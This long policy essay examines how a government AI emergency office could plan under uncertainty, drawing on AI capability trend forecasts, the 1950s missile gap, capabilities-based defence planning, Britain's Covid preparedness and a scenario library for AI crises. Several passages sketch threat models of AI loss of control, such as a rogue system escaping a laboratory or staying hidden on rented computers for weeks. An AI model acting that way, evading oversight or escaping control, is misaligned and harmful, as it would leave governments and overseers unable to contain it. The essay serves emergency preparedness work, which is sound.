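For February 2027, the older rate gives a task that takes a person about a working week, and the fastest rate gives one of more than a month.

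METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so by November AI had already reached the length projected for February 2027 at the older rate, but was at less than half the length projected for November at the fastest rate. If the length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 70 hours in February.

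So far, a planner who used the seven-month rate would have been under-prepared, and one who used the 3.1-month rate would have been over-prepared by a factor of about two. That much over-preparation is reasonable for a worst-case assumption, because actual capabilities should rarely reach the worst case.

These figures are uncertain. METR researcher Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 12-hour figure a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. Starting from 4 minutes, the same method gives about 50 hours for February 2027 if the 12-hour figure is replaced with 5.3 hours, and about 2,400 hours, more than a working year, if it is replaced with 66. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November tests help by including much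 longer tasks, but the February and November figures therefore come from different sets of tasks.

The starting date also matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 3.1-month trend starts at 4 minutes, so nearly three of its 7.5 doublings fell in the easier range below 30 minutes. Errors in timing the human testers matter less to the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that these errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

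Forecasters can also find a more alarming trend by switching to another measure. In November, OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, before their later training, predict text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that one measure of prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The acceleration is striking, but an emergency planner would struggle to translate it into a number of engineers or a type of attack.

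Critics can find slower trends. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark projections with data released by OpenAI and Google on the real work AI does inside the companies. One projection for September 2026 gave a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. METR's November tests also found weaknesses in judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

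Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI is about to replace whole research teams. It is less reassuring about attacks, because a criminal who can try a thousand times does not need an 80% success rate. For that threat, the office should probably use the 50% horizon or an even less demanding one. Naam's comparison applies better to a rogue system that has to stay hidden for weeks, since one mistake could expose it.

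Even the fastest past trend may underestimate future progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year before. Because some progress comes from more computing power, Cotra estimates that algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, that labour must have become four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easy ideas are found first. If these gains lead to further gains, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

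The doubling time makes a great difference to the office that opens in December 2028. A horizon of about 40 hours in late 2026 would grow in two years to about 11 working weeks if it doubled every seven months, and to about four and a half working years if it doubled every 3.1 months. A government should fix the measure, the success rate and the starting date before anyone calculates what the answer will cost, so that the test is harder to game.

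### The missile gap

American defence planners had much the same trouble with Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch the Sputnik satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets would have up to ten of these missiles ready for use by mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop published a still higher figure for 1961, with 1,000 Soviet missiles to 70 American ones.

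The agencies were estimating what Soviet industry could build if its leaders chose to. Their figures would have passed a causal-path test easily, because the Soviets had a working missile, the factories and a motive.

Several groups gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The US Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and its intelligence staff usually gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. Missile makers stood to win contracts. Democrats could accuse President Eisenhower of neglecting defence, and John F. Kennedy did so in his 1960 campaign. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also gained, and he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

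In August 1960, the first successful American spy satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. As late as June 1961, the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 missile launchers. By September, with more photographs, they had cut this to between 10 and 25. Historians now usually put the real number at about four, which means the missile gap was in America's favour.

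By then Eisenhower had added squadrons of long-range Atlas missiles and agreed to place shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In early 1961 Kennedy sped up the Polaris submarine programme and expanded production capacity for the new Minuteman missile. The missiles in Turkey became a bargaining point in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 Polaris submarines, and the Air Force had retired the Atlas. It is hard to say how much of the build-up the estimates caused, since Kennedy continued it after the photographs came in, and the Air Force had asked for far more Minutemen than it received.

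If the emergency office promises to prepare for the worst credible case, anyone who benefits from frightening scenarios has a reason to exaggerate what is credible. That includes AI developers and security firms, which have products to sell, and the office's own director, who will want a larger budget.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, gave the best reply in a 1967 speech. He admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal. But he did not think the 1961 decision was unjustified, because the government lacked that information at the time. U-2 planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union by May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down and the flights ended. The lack of missiles in the pictures proved little about the rest of the country.

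This reply is mostly right, though it excuses the Air Force too easily, because the Navy's analysts made a much more accurate estimate from the same evidence. The high estimates were defensible until photographs gave analysts something to count, and then they fell quickly. A government that assumes the worst about AI because it cannot see inside the laboratories should therefore spend some of its preparation budget on finding out what they can do.

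Developers currently control much of what outsiders can see of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but a government can obtain such evidence in confidence, as one did with satellite photographs.

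Inspectors would still have a harder job than the analysts of 1961. A launch site took a long time to build and was visible from above during construction, so a photograph also gave some warning of the next year or two. A government that inspected every laboratory in December 2026 would learn what AI could do at that time, but developers could train several new generations of models before the office opens.

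## The case for preparing across a range of capabilities

A scenario can be severe in one respect and easy in another. An army big enough to overrun a country takes weeks to assemble, so planners who assume a huge invasion usually assume plenty of warning too. An emergency office that prepares only for an extremely capable AI system escaping from a large laboratory may similarly count on the laboratory's staff to raise the alarm. It could then do little if a weaker system caused trouble on rented computers and nobody admitted responsibility.

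In the 1990s, American defence planners developed capabilities-based planning, a method of preparing for a range of possible wars. They were beginning to doubt that future wars would resemble the two they were preparing for.

### Two wars on paper

For nearly four decades, the Pentagon planned its forces around one or two very demanding wars, expecting that forces able to win those wars could handle most others. The RAND analyst Paul Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), calls this a trick that worked because of the Soviet Union, which threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Preparing for such a broad threat involved almost everything the armed forces could do.

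After the Soviet Union collapsed, the defence secretary Les Aspin planned for two regional wars instead in his Bottom-Up Review of 1993. In one scenario, Iraq attacked Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and in the other, North Korea invaded the South. General Colin Powell had suggested using two generic wars, East and West, but Aspin found them too abstract. Aspin also expected peacekeeping and smaller interventions, and concluded that largely the same forces could handle them. By the next review, in 1997, the armed services were complaining that these operations caused serious problems (Schrader, Lewis and Brown, 2003, *Quadrennial Defense Review 2001*), but the Pentagon kept the two-war requirement.

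Planners tried to be cautious by assuming larger Iraqi and North Korean forces than they thought likely. Davis says this still tested only some of the capabilities the United States needed, and that the planners were very optimistic about others. For example, they assumed American forces would have well-stocked bases near the fighting. His studies suggested that an extra division often mattered less than what American forces could do with little warning in the first days.

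Neither war happened as its scenario described. *Bad Idea*, a 2017 essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the United States was the invader in Iraq, and that North Korea had still not invaded the South. American troops instead spent years fighting insurgents, which neither scenario had prepared them for.

The US Department of Defense officially changed its approach in its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, which it sent to Congress on 30 September 2001 but had largely finished before the attacks of September 11. Under the new "capabilities-based" approach, planners would think more about "how an adversary might fight" than about who the adversary was or where the war would be. The review kept a looser version of the two-war requirement, under which American forces had to be able to defeat aggressors in any two of four regions at overlapping times. It left the size of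 the forces unchanged, and Senator Carl Levin called it "full of decisions deferred", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The QDR Goes to War* (2001).

### Davis's method

Under Davis's definition, planners accept that the future is uncertain and look for capabilities "suitable for a wide range of modern-day challenges and circumstances", within a budget that forces them to choose. The definition includes a budget because the method would otherwise amount to preparing for everything.

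Planners start by listing plausible conflicts. Davis's list has 15, including a Russian threat to the Baltic states, an attack on terrorists in Afghanistan and the invasion of an unnamed "rogue state" to change its government. He thinks such a list is useful mainly for stretching the imagination, since planners can learn little from a conflict's name about how hard it would be to fight.

They then vary the circumstances within each conflict. Davis groups these under the political background, each side's strategy, the size of the forces, how well they fight, the terrain and weather, and any remaining assumptions. In one example, American forces try to halt an invading army within 100 km using air and missile attacks alone. The analysts varied five quantities:

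| Quantity | Easier value | Harder value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the invading army | 35 km a day | 70 km a day |
| Armoured vehicles to destroy before it halts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Delay before attacks can get past its air defences | 1 day | 5 days |
| Aircraft or equivalent available at the start | 200 | 100 |
| Vehicles each one destroys per day | 8 | 4 |

Two values for each of five quantities give 2⁵, or 32, versions of the same war. If the invaders' air defences hold out for five days, the invaders cover 175 km before the first attack, even at the slower speed. They have then already passed the 100 km line, so doubling the number of aircraft makes no difference. A planner whose only scenario had a one-day delay would never discover this, and might spend the whole budget on aircraft.

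Planners then test each possible purchase against all the versions. Davis wants the results to show where an option does well, where it is marginal and where it fails, because a single average would hide the failures. He also prefers building blocks, such as a headquarters team or a type of weapon, that planners can test separately and commanders can combine as needed.

Finally, planners choose within the budget. Davis illustrates this with a scorecard of invented numbers, giving explicit weights to two classes of conflict, to managing the forces, and to reassuring allies and deterring enemies. The existing forces score 5 out of 10. A package of small bombs raises the score to 6.2 for $50 million, and a surveillance and communications package raises it to 7 for $2 billion. The score divided by the cost in billions of dollars is 123 for the bombs and 4 for the communications package.

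That formula overstates the value of cheap options because it includes in their scores the five points the existing forces already earn. A $50 million purchase that improved nothing would score 100, higher than everything on the list except the bombs. Dividing only the improvement by the cost is fairer, and the bombs still rank first. Davis's more important advice is to change the weights and assumptions and see which options keep ranking highly.

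### Threats are still part of the plan

Capabilities-based planning still considers enemies, though its name suggests otherwise to many people. CSIS calls the idea that it ignores them a myth and says it differs from threat-based planning in the range of threats examined. Davis had already called the contrast between the two a "red herring", since nobody seriously proposed spending nearly $400 billion a year on defence against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise criticises threat-based planning more for relying on single, fixed scenarios than for using threats.

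The Pentagon helped create the confusion with its 2001 review, which put so much emphasis on how enemies fight, and so little on who they are, that readers could easily conclude that particular enemies no longer mattered. CSIS thinks the description was so poor that the term can't be salvaged.

Planners still need specific scenarios because they can't test a plan against a generality. Davis adds that people think harder about a danger that feels real. The emergency office would have to study, for example, the theft of a particular company's model, but in several versions and alongside other emergencies.

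CSIS also accepts that specific scenarios become more useful as planners become more certain of them. If the government knew that criminals looking for software flaws would be the only serious AI danger in 2028, it could save money by preparing for them alone. Preparing across a range is worth its extra cost only because the government lacks that certainty.

### Britain's wrong pandemic

Covid-19 shows that a government can prepare for a severe enough disaster and still prepare badly. Hallett (2024), who chairs the Covid-19 public inquiry, concludes in its *Module 1 report* that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

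In their 2019 risk assessment, officials used two scenarios for infectious disease. An influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and make half the population ill. Any other new disease would kill 200 people and make 2,000 ill, figures they based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Covid-19 killed fewer people than in the influenza scenario, so the main problem was not that officials had planned for too mild a disease.

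Officials also made different assumptions about what they could do in each scenario. They assumed they could not stop pandemic influenza from spreading, and planned to cope with the sick and the dead. They assumed that basic contact tracing, which means finding and warning the people a patient has met, would control the smaller outbreak. Because they planned to use contact tracing only in a small outbreak, they had no reason to build a testing and tracing system that could grow to cover the whole country, and Britain did not have one in 2020.

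Even the plan for the smaller outbreak may not have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for this plan but received only internal plans from two public health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national one had ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that officials could not reasonably plan for everything. Using several pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than her team had, and the system relied on adapting existing response capabilities quickly. Hallett agrees that it was rational to plan for influenza, which remains the greatest pandemic risk. But she thinks officials could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic after SARS and MERS, which are both coronavirus diseases.

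Two more scenarios would have closed the gap, which weakens Hammond's objection. Officials could have asked whether a disease would spread nationally and whether contact tracing could slow it. Those two questions produce four combinations, and the existing scenarios covered only two. They did not include the one that mattered in 2020, a national outbreak that tracing could slow.

Adding a third scenario would not by itself have got any laboratories built. Hallett also found that officials had failed to connect their risk assessments with their plans for dealing with those risks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios towards a wider range. Officials added more general pandemic scenarios in 2022, which Hallett welcomed, though she thought the work was unfinished.

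### Rating responses to an AI crisis

Mengesha and colleagues apply the same approach to AI. They ask which response capabilities a government would need across many kinds of AI crisis, without first deciding which crisis is most likely.

The scenario library covers four classes of danger: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. Each class has three yes-or-no features, which make eight combinations, and the aim was to find a scenario for each. For cyber attacks, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated in few hands, and whether the AI acts without human approval. For loss of control, one feature is whether AI has already been improving itself. A full set would have 32 scenarios, and the library has just under 30.

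Declaring the features in advance makes it harder to fill the library with one kind of threat. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and its list of required capabilities also emphasised terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues introduced a bias of their own by preferring more severe scenarios when several fitted the same combination of features.

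Each of the 65 response capabilities combines an action and a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. To assess a capability in a given scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates. Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government put it together in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? The rater then scores the capability from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and, separately, on the harm that using it would cause. A combined score would hide the trade-off between the two in a drastic step such as shutting down a large data centre.

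A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its priorities:

| Decision rule | A response capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it is at least partly effective and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | it changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | it is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
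| Worst-case | it passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

A preparation's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes that rule. For example, a team of investigators that passes the no-regret rule in 14 of 28 scenarios scores 0.5.

Mengesha and colleagues have so far run only a small pilot, in which they rated 13 of the 65 response capabilities themselves, each at most twice, instead of using a panel of outside experts. The full grid has 1,820 pairs of response capability and scenario, with up to five judgements for each. The team says it considers the specific ranking tentative.

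In the pilot, two kinds of coordination, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part in a response.

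The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the five require only partial effectiveness. Under the stricter decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, and containing a deployed AI system ranked first at 0.32, or about nine in 28. The ranking changes because good coordination helps a little in most crises, whereas containment can end a crisis but is needed less often.

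Another convention probably raises coordination's rating. Raters had to assume that anything a response capability passes work to already exists, so a coordinating team gets credit for directing investigators and engineers whom the government may not have hired. A real office that funded coordination first would not get the full benefit until the other capabilities were in place.

The order of purchase matters even more for the worst emergencies. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 response capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government that bought only the six highest-ranked capabilities would still be unable to manage such a crisis. For these scenarios, planners should compare complete sets of capabilities as well as ranking them individually.

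In the pilot, four response capabilities appeared only in the existential scenarios. All four are forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. The list is short enough for the emergency office to investigate as added protection against the very worst cases, even if it mostly prepares for milder crises. But 52 response capabilities are still unrated, so the list could easily grow.

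Starting early looks especially important for loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the gap between the response capabilities a crisis would require and those a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber attacks. These figures are guesses by a small team about crises that no government has faced, but public health agencies and cyber security centres plausibly do give governments a head start on biological and cyber attacks.

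### Five futures and a wide spread of dates

The British government already has a set of broad AI scenarios it could use. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science describes five versions of 2030 without giving their likelihoods, and encourages departments to test policies against them. "Take-Off" is the most extreme. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI matches most people at most mental tasks.

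The office drew up the first edition in 2023, starting from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes. Its staff reduced the 32 combinations to 13 that made sense, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition treats AI's effect on jobs as a separate, sixth uncertainty and adds a scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more opportunities.

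The most useful comparison for the emergency office is between Slow Burn and Open Frontier. AI capability is the same in both, but security scores 4 out of 5 in Slow Burn and 2 in Open Frontier. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. An office that planned only around AI capability would prepare identically for both, although it would have far more work in Open Frontier.

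Even the lowest capability level in the five scenarios is well above that of AI in mid-2026, so planners cannot use them to test a policy against AI that stops improving. At that lowest level, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself. This already looks too low for mathematics, where AI was settling famous open problems within months of the scenarios' publication, so planners have to update a range just as they would a single forecast.

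Mengesha and colleagues checked their scenario library against these five futures and found that every scenario could occur in at least two. They take this as a sign that their results fit the government's view of what might happen. This test is fairly weak, because both could be futures with very capable AI, and most of the scenarios don't fit Slow Burn. A minister who expects slow progress could still reasonably doubt that the office needs everything on their list.

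Toby Ord also argues for planning across a range, but he still assigns probabilities. In his essay for Forethought, he gives an 80% chance that AI will transform the world between 3 and 100 years from now. He worries that ministers who hear about such wide uncertainty will pick the date they prefer. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans for no eruption because the experts consider that credible too.

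Ord wants governments to hedge by giving early dates more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI arrives early. He also defends slow projects. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the chance were 50%, it would keep half, and would still match or beat quicker alternatives if it had been at least twice as valuable to begin with.

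The same reasoning suggests that the emergency office should do both quick and slow work. It could sign standby contracts with security firms within months, and fund university training that produces specialists in five years. Ord also expects the world to be very different in the case of a late arrival, perhaps with different leading companies and a different chip industry. Parliament would therefore do better to write shutdown powers that apply to any large computing facility than powers tied to the companies and hardware of 2026.

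### Where the weights go

Ord's approach needs a probability distribution, which critics can dispute. Mengesha and colleagues avoid that dispute by giving their scenarios no weights. But calculating the share of scenarios in which a response capability passes still gives each one equal weight. Seven of their scenarios threaten human existence, so those seven get about a quarter of the total weight. That figure comes from which scenarios the team included, not from a forecast of how likely they are.

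Whoever adds scenarios can therefore change the ranking. Suppose a team of software engineers passes in eight of 28 scenarios, all eight of them cyber attacks, and scores 0.29. If an official adds four more cyber attacks in which the team passes, its score rises to 12/32, or 0.38, although the world is no more dangerous. An official who wanted a larger cyber budget would only need to argue that the library should describe cyber attacks in more detail, not that they were likely.

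Mengesha and colleagues admit this, writing that without weights, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting", and that adding weights would bring back the prediction problem they were trying to avoid. Choosing the features in advance limits the manipulation, but someone still has to choose them and the four classes of danger.

Their admission is to their credit, but it leaves the choice of weights to be made. The emergency office could follow Davis and publish the results under several sets of weights, including one that favours slow progress and one that favours Take-Off. Anything that ranks highly under all of them is a good early purchase, and the rest would at least show ministers which disagreement they have to settle. (This is close to robust decision making, the tradition on which Mengesha and colleagues draw.)

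The method for AI also lacks the last step of Davis's method. Its harm scale puts financial and operational costs in the lowest category, so a list of emergency telephone numbers and a billion-pound monitoring centre could both pass the do-no-harm rule. Mengesha and colleagues say their ratings give an order of priority but do not divide up a budget.

The ratings also don't show how much of each response capability the government should buy. An office that can isolate one data centre may be helpless against a rogue system running in fifty, just as contact tracers who could handle a few thousand patients could not handle millions. To decide how much to buy, the government still has to assume some level of AI capability.

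## What capabilities-based planning cost where it was tried

Between 2002 and 2005, three parts of the American government adopted capabilities-based planning. The armed forces used it to decide which weapons they needed, the Missile Defense Agency used it to build interceptors, and the Department of Homeland Security used it to prepare states and cities for disasters. None of them followed Davis's method closely, so their troubles are evidence about both the method and how large organisations change it.

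### From a gap to a weapon

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, complained that the Pentagon's system for setting weapons requirements led it to require things it shouldn't and omit things it should require. Each service wrote requirements to suit its own plans, and the resulting weapons often duplicated one another or could not exchange information. In 2003 the Pentagon replaced that system with the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). Under JCIDS, planners had to identify a gap in what the forces could do together before choosing a particular ship or aircraft.

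*Defense Acquisitions* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, describes how a proposal moved through the Pentagon. A sponsor, usually the army, navy or air force, first studied a gap in military capabilities, and this study could take a year or more. The sponsor then wrote an "initial capabilities document" that described the gap and ranked possible ways to fill it, which could include new training or tactics as well as equipment. A gatekeeper on the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, decided how much joint review the proposal needed and sent it to a board responsible for an area such as logistics or intelligence. The sponsor also had to answer comments from other parts of the Pentagon.

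The most important proposals went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior officer from each service. If the council "validated" the need, the sponsor compared possible solutions, chose one and went through the process again with a second document, which set measurable performance targets for the chosen weapon. The sponsor submitted a third document before production.

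Validating a proposal did not fund it, because the Pentagon set budgets through a separate process. The council could therefore validate a proposal without giving up anything else.

JCIDS sometimes worked as its designers had hoped. When the Navy proposed a precision landing system for its new aircraft carriers, the board reviewing it noticed that the Air Force had a similar need and found that one proposal could meet both needs. But officials told the auditors that such reviews had little influence overall. The Army and the Air Force, for example, bought two similar drones from the same manufacturer under separate contracts.

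### No recorded rejections

GAO looked at 90 initial proposals submitted since 2003. Individual services sponsored 60 of them, or 67%. The combatant commands, which plan and fight wars, sponsored only 12, and the Joint Staff and the review boards together sponsored 11.

Much of this imbalance was due to staffing. Army and Air Force officials said they had several hundred people working on capability planning, while most of the review boards had 12 or fewer. A single assessment could cost several million dollars and take several staff-years. The boards therefore spent most of their time reading what the services sent them, and some members said they lacked the expertise to question a sponsor's cost estimates.

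The auditors also tracked 203 proposals, counting both initial and second-stage documents. The council had validated 140, another 57 were still under review, and sponsors had let the other six lapse. The auditors found none listed as rejected. The council was slightly stricter than this suggests, because reviewers sent weak proposals back for more work, but sponsors usually revised and resubmitted them. Officials confirmed that nobody ranked proposals for different kinds of mission against one another.

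The Pentagon already had more weapons programmes than it could afford, and GAO warned that approving nearly everything would make this worse. Its figures allow a rough check:

| Fiscal year | Cost still to pay on major programmes | Annual funding | Years of funding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $403 billion | $94 billion | 4.3 |
| 2002 | $367 billion | $111 billion | 3.3 |
| 2003 | $716 billion | $137 billion | 5.2 |
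| 2004 (JCIDS begins) | $780 billion | $148 billion | 5.3 |
| 2007 | $927 billion | $160 billion | 5.8 |

The backlog grew most between 2002 and 2003, before JCIDS was in use, so JCIDS did not create most of it. But JCIDS failed to correct the overload, and the backlog grew somewhat under it.

The Pentagon later changed its rules. From January 2012, review boards had to set joint priorities among validated needs, and urgent requests from current operations were to get an answer within 15 days. GAO then marked its recommendation on priorities as implemented. This shows that the manual changed, but it is weaker evidence that the services began to give anything up.

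### Where the 800 days came from

By the 2020s, the best-known complaint about JCIDS was that it took more than 800 days. This claim helped end the system, but its origin is less clear than people who repeat it tend to suggest.

Congress had already tried to speed up the process. Reforms that took effect in November 2018 limited the council to requirements that affected more than one service and let each service approve its own. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) tried to measure whether the reforms had helped, but the Joint Staff's data were too unreliable to tell. When someone opened a document that the council had already validated, the database replaced the validation date with the current date, which could make a review appear to have taken a year longer than it did.

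The auditors compared the database with the sponsors' own records for 11 documents. In the worst case, the database showed 1,354 days and the sponsor's records showed 143. The median was 287 days in the database and 174 in the sponsors' records. None of the 11 documents met the 103-day target in official guidance, and GAO found no analytical basis for that target. Some of the delay had little to do with JCIDS. One Air Force programme lost more than six months while Air Force managers argued about its funding priority.

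A twelfth document did show about 800 days in the database, but its sponsor had withdrawn it from the process altogether.

The figure that critics use probably comes from a study published eight months later, *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS)* (2022). Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues modelled the process with data on 20 Navy documents and estimated that preparing and validating an initial document and then a second-stage one took an average of 852 days. Their data came from the same database that GAO had found unreliable, though the errors may not have affected these 20 documents much. The researchers had no access to the classified contents and warned that their sample was limited.

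Later publications simplified the claim. In *Required to Fail*, a February 2025 Hudson Institute paper, Patt and Greenwalt wrote that JCIDS took more than 800 days "to validate requirements". In August 2025, an opinion article in Breaking Defense said it took 800 days to approve "a single requirement document", which the 2022 study does not support.

Still, the critics were right that the whole route was slow. In 2008 the auditors had found that validation took an average of 319 days for an initial document and 242 for a second-stage one. Sponsors had also spent a year or more preparing the first document before submitting it, so a total of more than two years for both is quite believable. The error matters mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. If a single review takes 800 days, the reviewers are the obvious problem, but if the 800 days cover two rounds of drafting and review, merging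 the documents might help as much as abolishing the council. Mansouri and colleagues estimated that a merged document would cut the average from 852 days to 444.

### The end of JCIDS

Defense News' *Burn it down* (2025) reports that Greenwalt and Patt counted at least ten failed attempts to fix the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). On 20 August 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to abolish it within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

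The order returned most decisions about requirements to the individual services, which had made them before 2003. The council stopped approving the services' documents, except where the law still required it. Instead, it must now rank the forces' most important joint operational problems each year. A new board, which the deputy secretary co-chairs, picks problems from the top of the list and recommends money for solving them.

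The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) directs budget officials to hold part of the total in reserve each year, beginning with fiscal 2027, and release it for solutions to the ranked problems. The board can also recommend ending programmes. This directly answers the 2008 audit, because when a ranking controls money, someone has to lose out. The order also forbids new layers of review that might slow the process, although it creates a board and an engineering group.

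*Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026) reported on 30 January 2026 that the detailed replacement was formally in force. It is too new to judge. Mark Gunzinger, a former Pentagon official, called it an improvement on JCIDS but noted that the order gives no role to the policy office that writes the national defence strategy. The services also once again have most of the authority to write their own requirements, the practice that drew the original complaint.

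### Missile defence without fixed requirements

The Missile Defense Agency had almost the opposite problem. JCIDS never slowed it down, because in January 2002 Rumsfeld released it from the ordinary requirements process and let it postpone the usual acquisition rules until a weapon was ready to hand over to one of the services.

The agency's officials called their approach capability-based, but they meant something narrower than Davis did. They would field whatever the technology could deliver, in two-year blocks, and improve it later. They would not specify in advance exactly which missiles the system had to stop.

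The freedom did speed up deployment. The agency put its first long-range interceptors into silos in Alaska in July 2004, two and a half years after Rumsfeld's decision, although earlier administrations had done much of the development. But the agency had not finished testing the interceptors, and they hit their targets in only a little over half of the intercept tests between 1999 and 2019.

Congress's auditors complained for years that they could not hold the agency to a plan. When work fell behind, the agency could move it to the next two-year block, which made it hard to compare a block's cost with its original estimate. By 2021 the United States had invested more than $174 billion in the effort.

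The agency's worst recent failure was the redesigned kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that separates in space and destroys a warhead by colliding with it. The new version was supposed to be more reliable. As North Korea's missiles improved, the agency sped up the work by overlapping development with production and planning fewer flight tests. The Pentagon cancelled the project in August 2019, after its cost had more than tripled, and tightened outside oversight of the agency's large programmes in 2020.

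Planning without an enemy is hard to blame for this, because the agency knew which country it was worried about and hurried because of that country's progress. Hitting a warhead in space is also extremely hard, so a conventional programme might have failed too. The exemption from normal rules looks like a more plausible cause, because it removed checks that might have exposed the problems earlier. The missing requirement did cause a separate problem, though. Without an agreed number and type of missiles to stop, neither Congress nor the agency could easily say whether $174 billion was too little or too much.

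### Fifteen disasters

The Department of Homeland Security took its definition of capabilities-based planning almost word for word from Davis. To apply it, officials wrote 15 national planning scenarios in the years just after September 11 and used them to work out which response capabilities the country needed.

The 12 terrorism scenarios included a nuclear explosion in a city, an anthrax release, attacks with nerve gas and chlorine, a cyber attack and the deliberate infection of farm animals. The other three scenarios were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. If all the scenarios are weighted equally, a response capability that helps only after a bombing can rank above one that helps in every flood.

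Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, soon after officials had drawn up the list, which included a hurricane scenario. In July 2004, federal and Louisiana officials had also held an exercise in which a fictional storm called Pam flooded the same city. The exercise revealed problems with evacuation and shelter, but much of the follow-up work was unfinished when Katrina hit, partly because the money for it had run short.

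The government kept using the 15 scenarios for several more years, although it grouped them into eight sets. They still did not include an industrial accident on the scale of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. In 2011 President Obama ordered a new approach to national preparedness, under which states and cities began to assess the threats and hazards most relevant to them.

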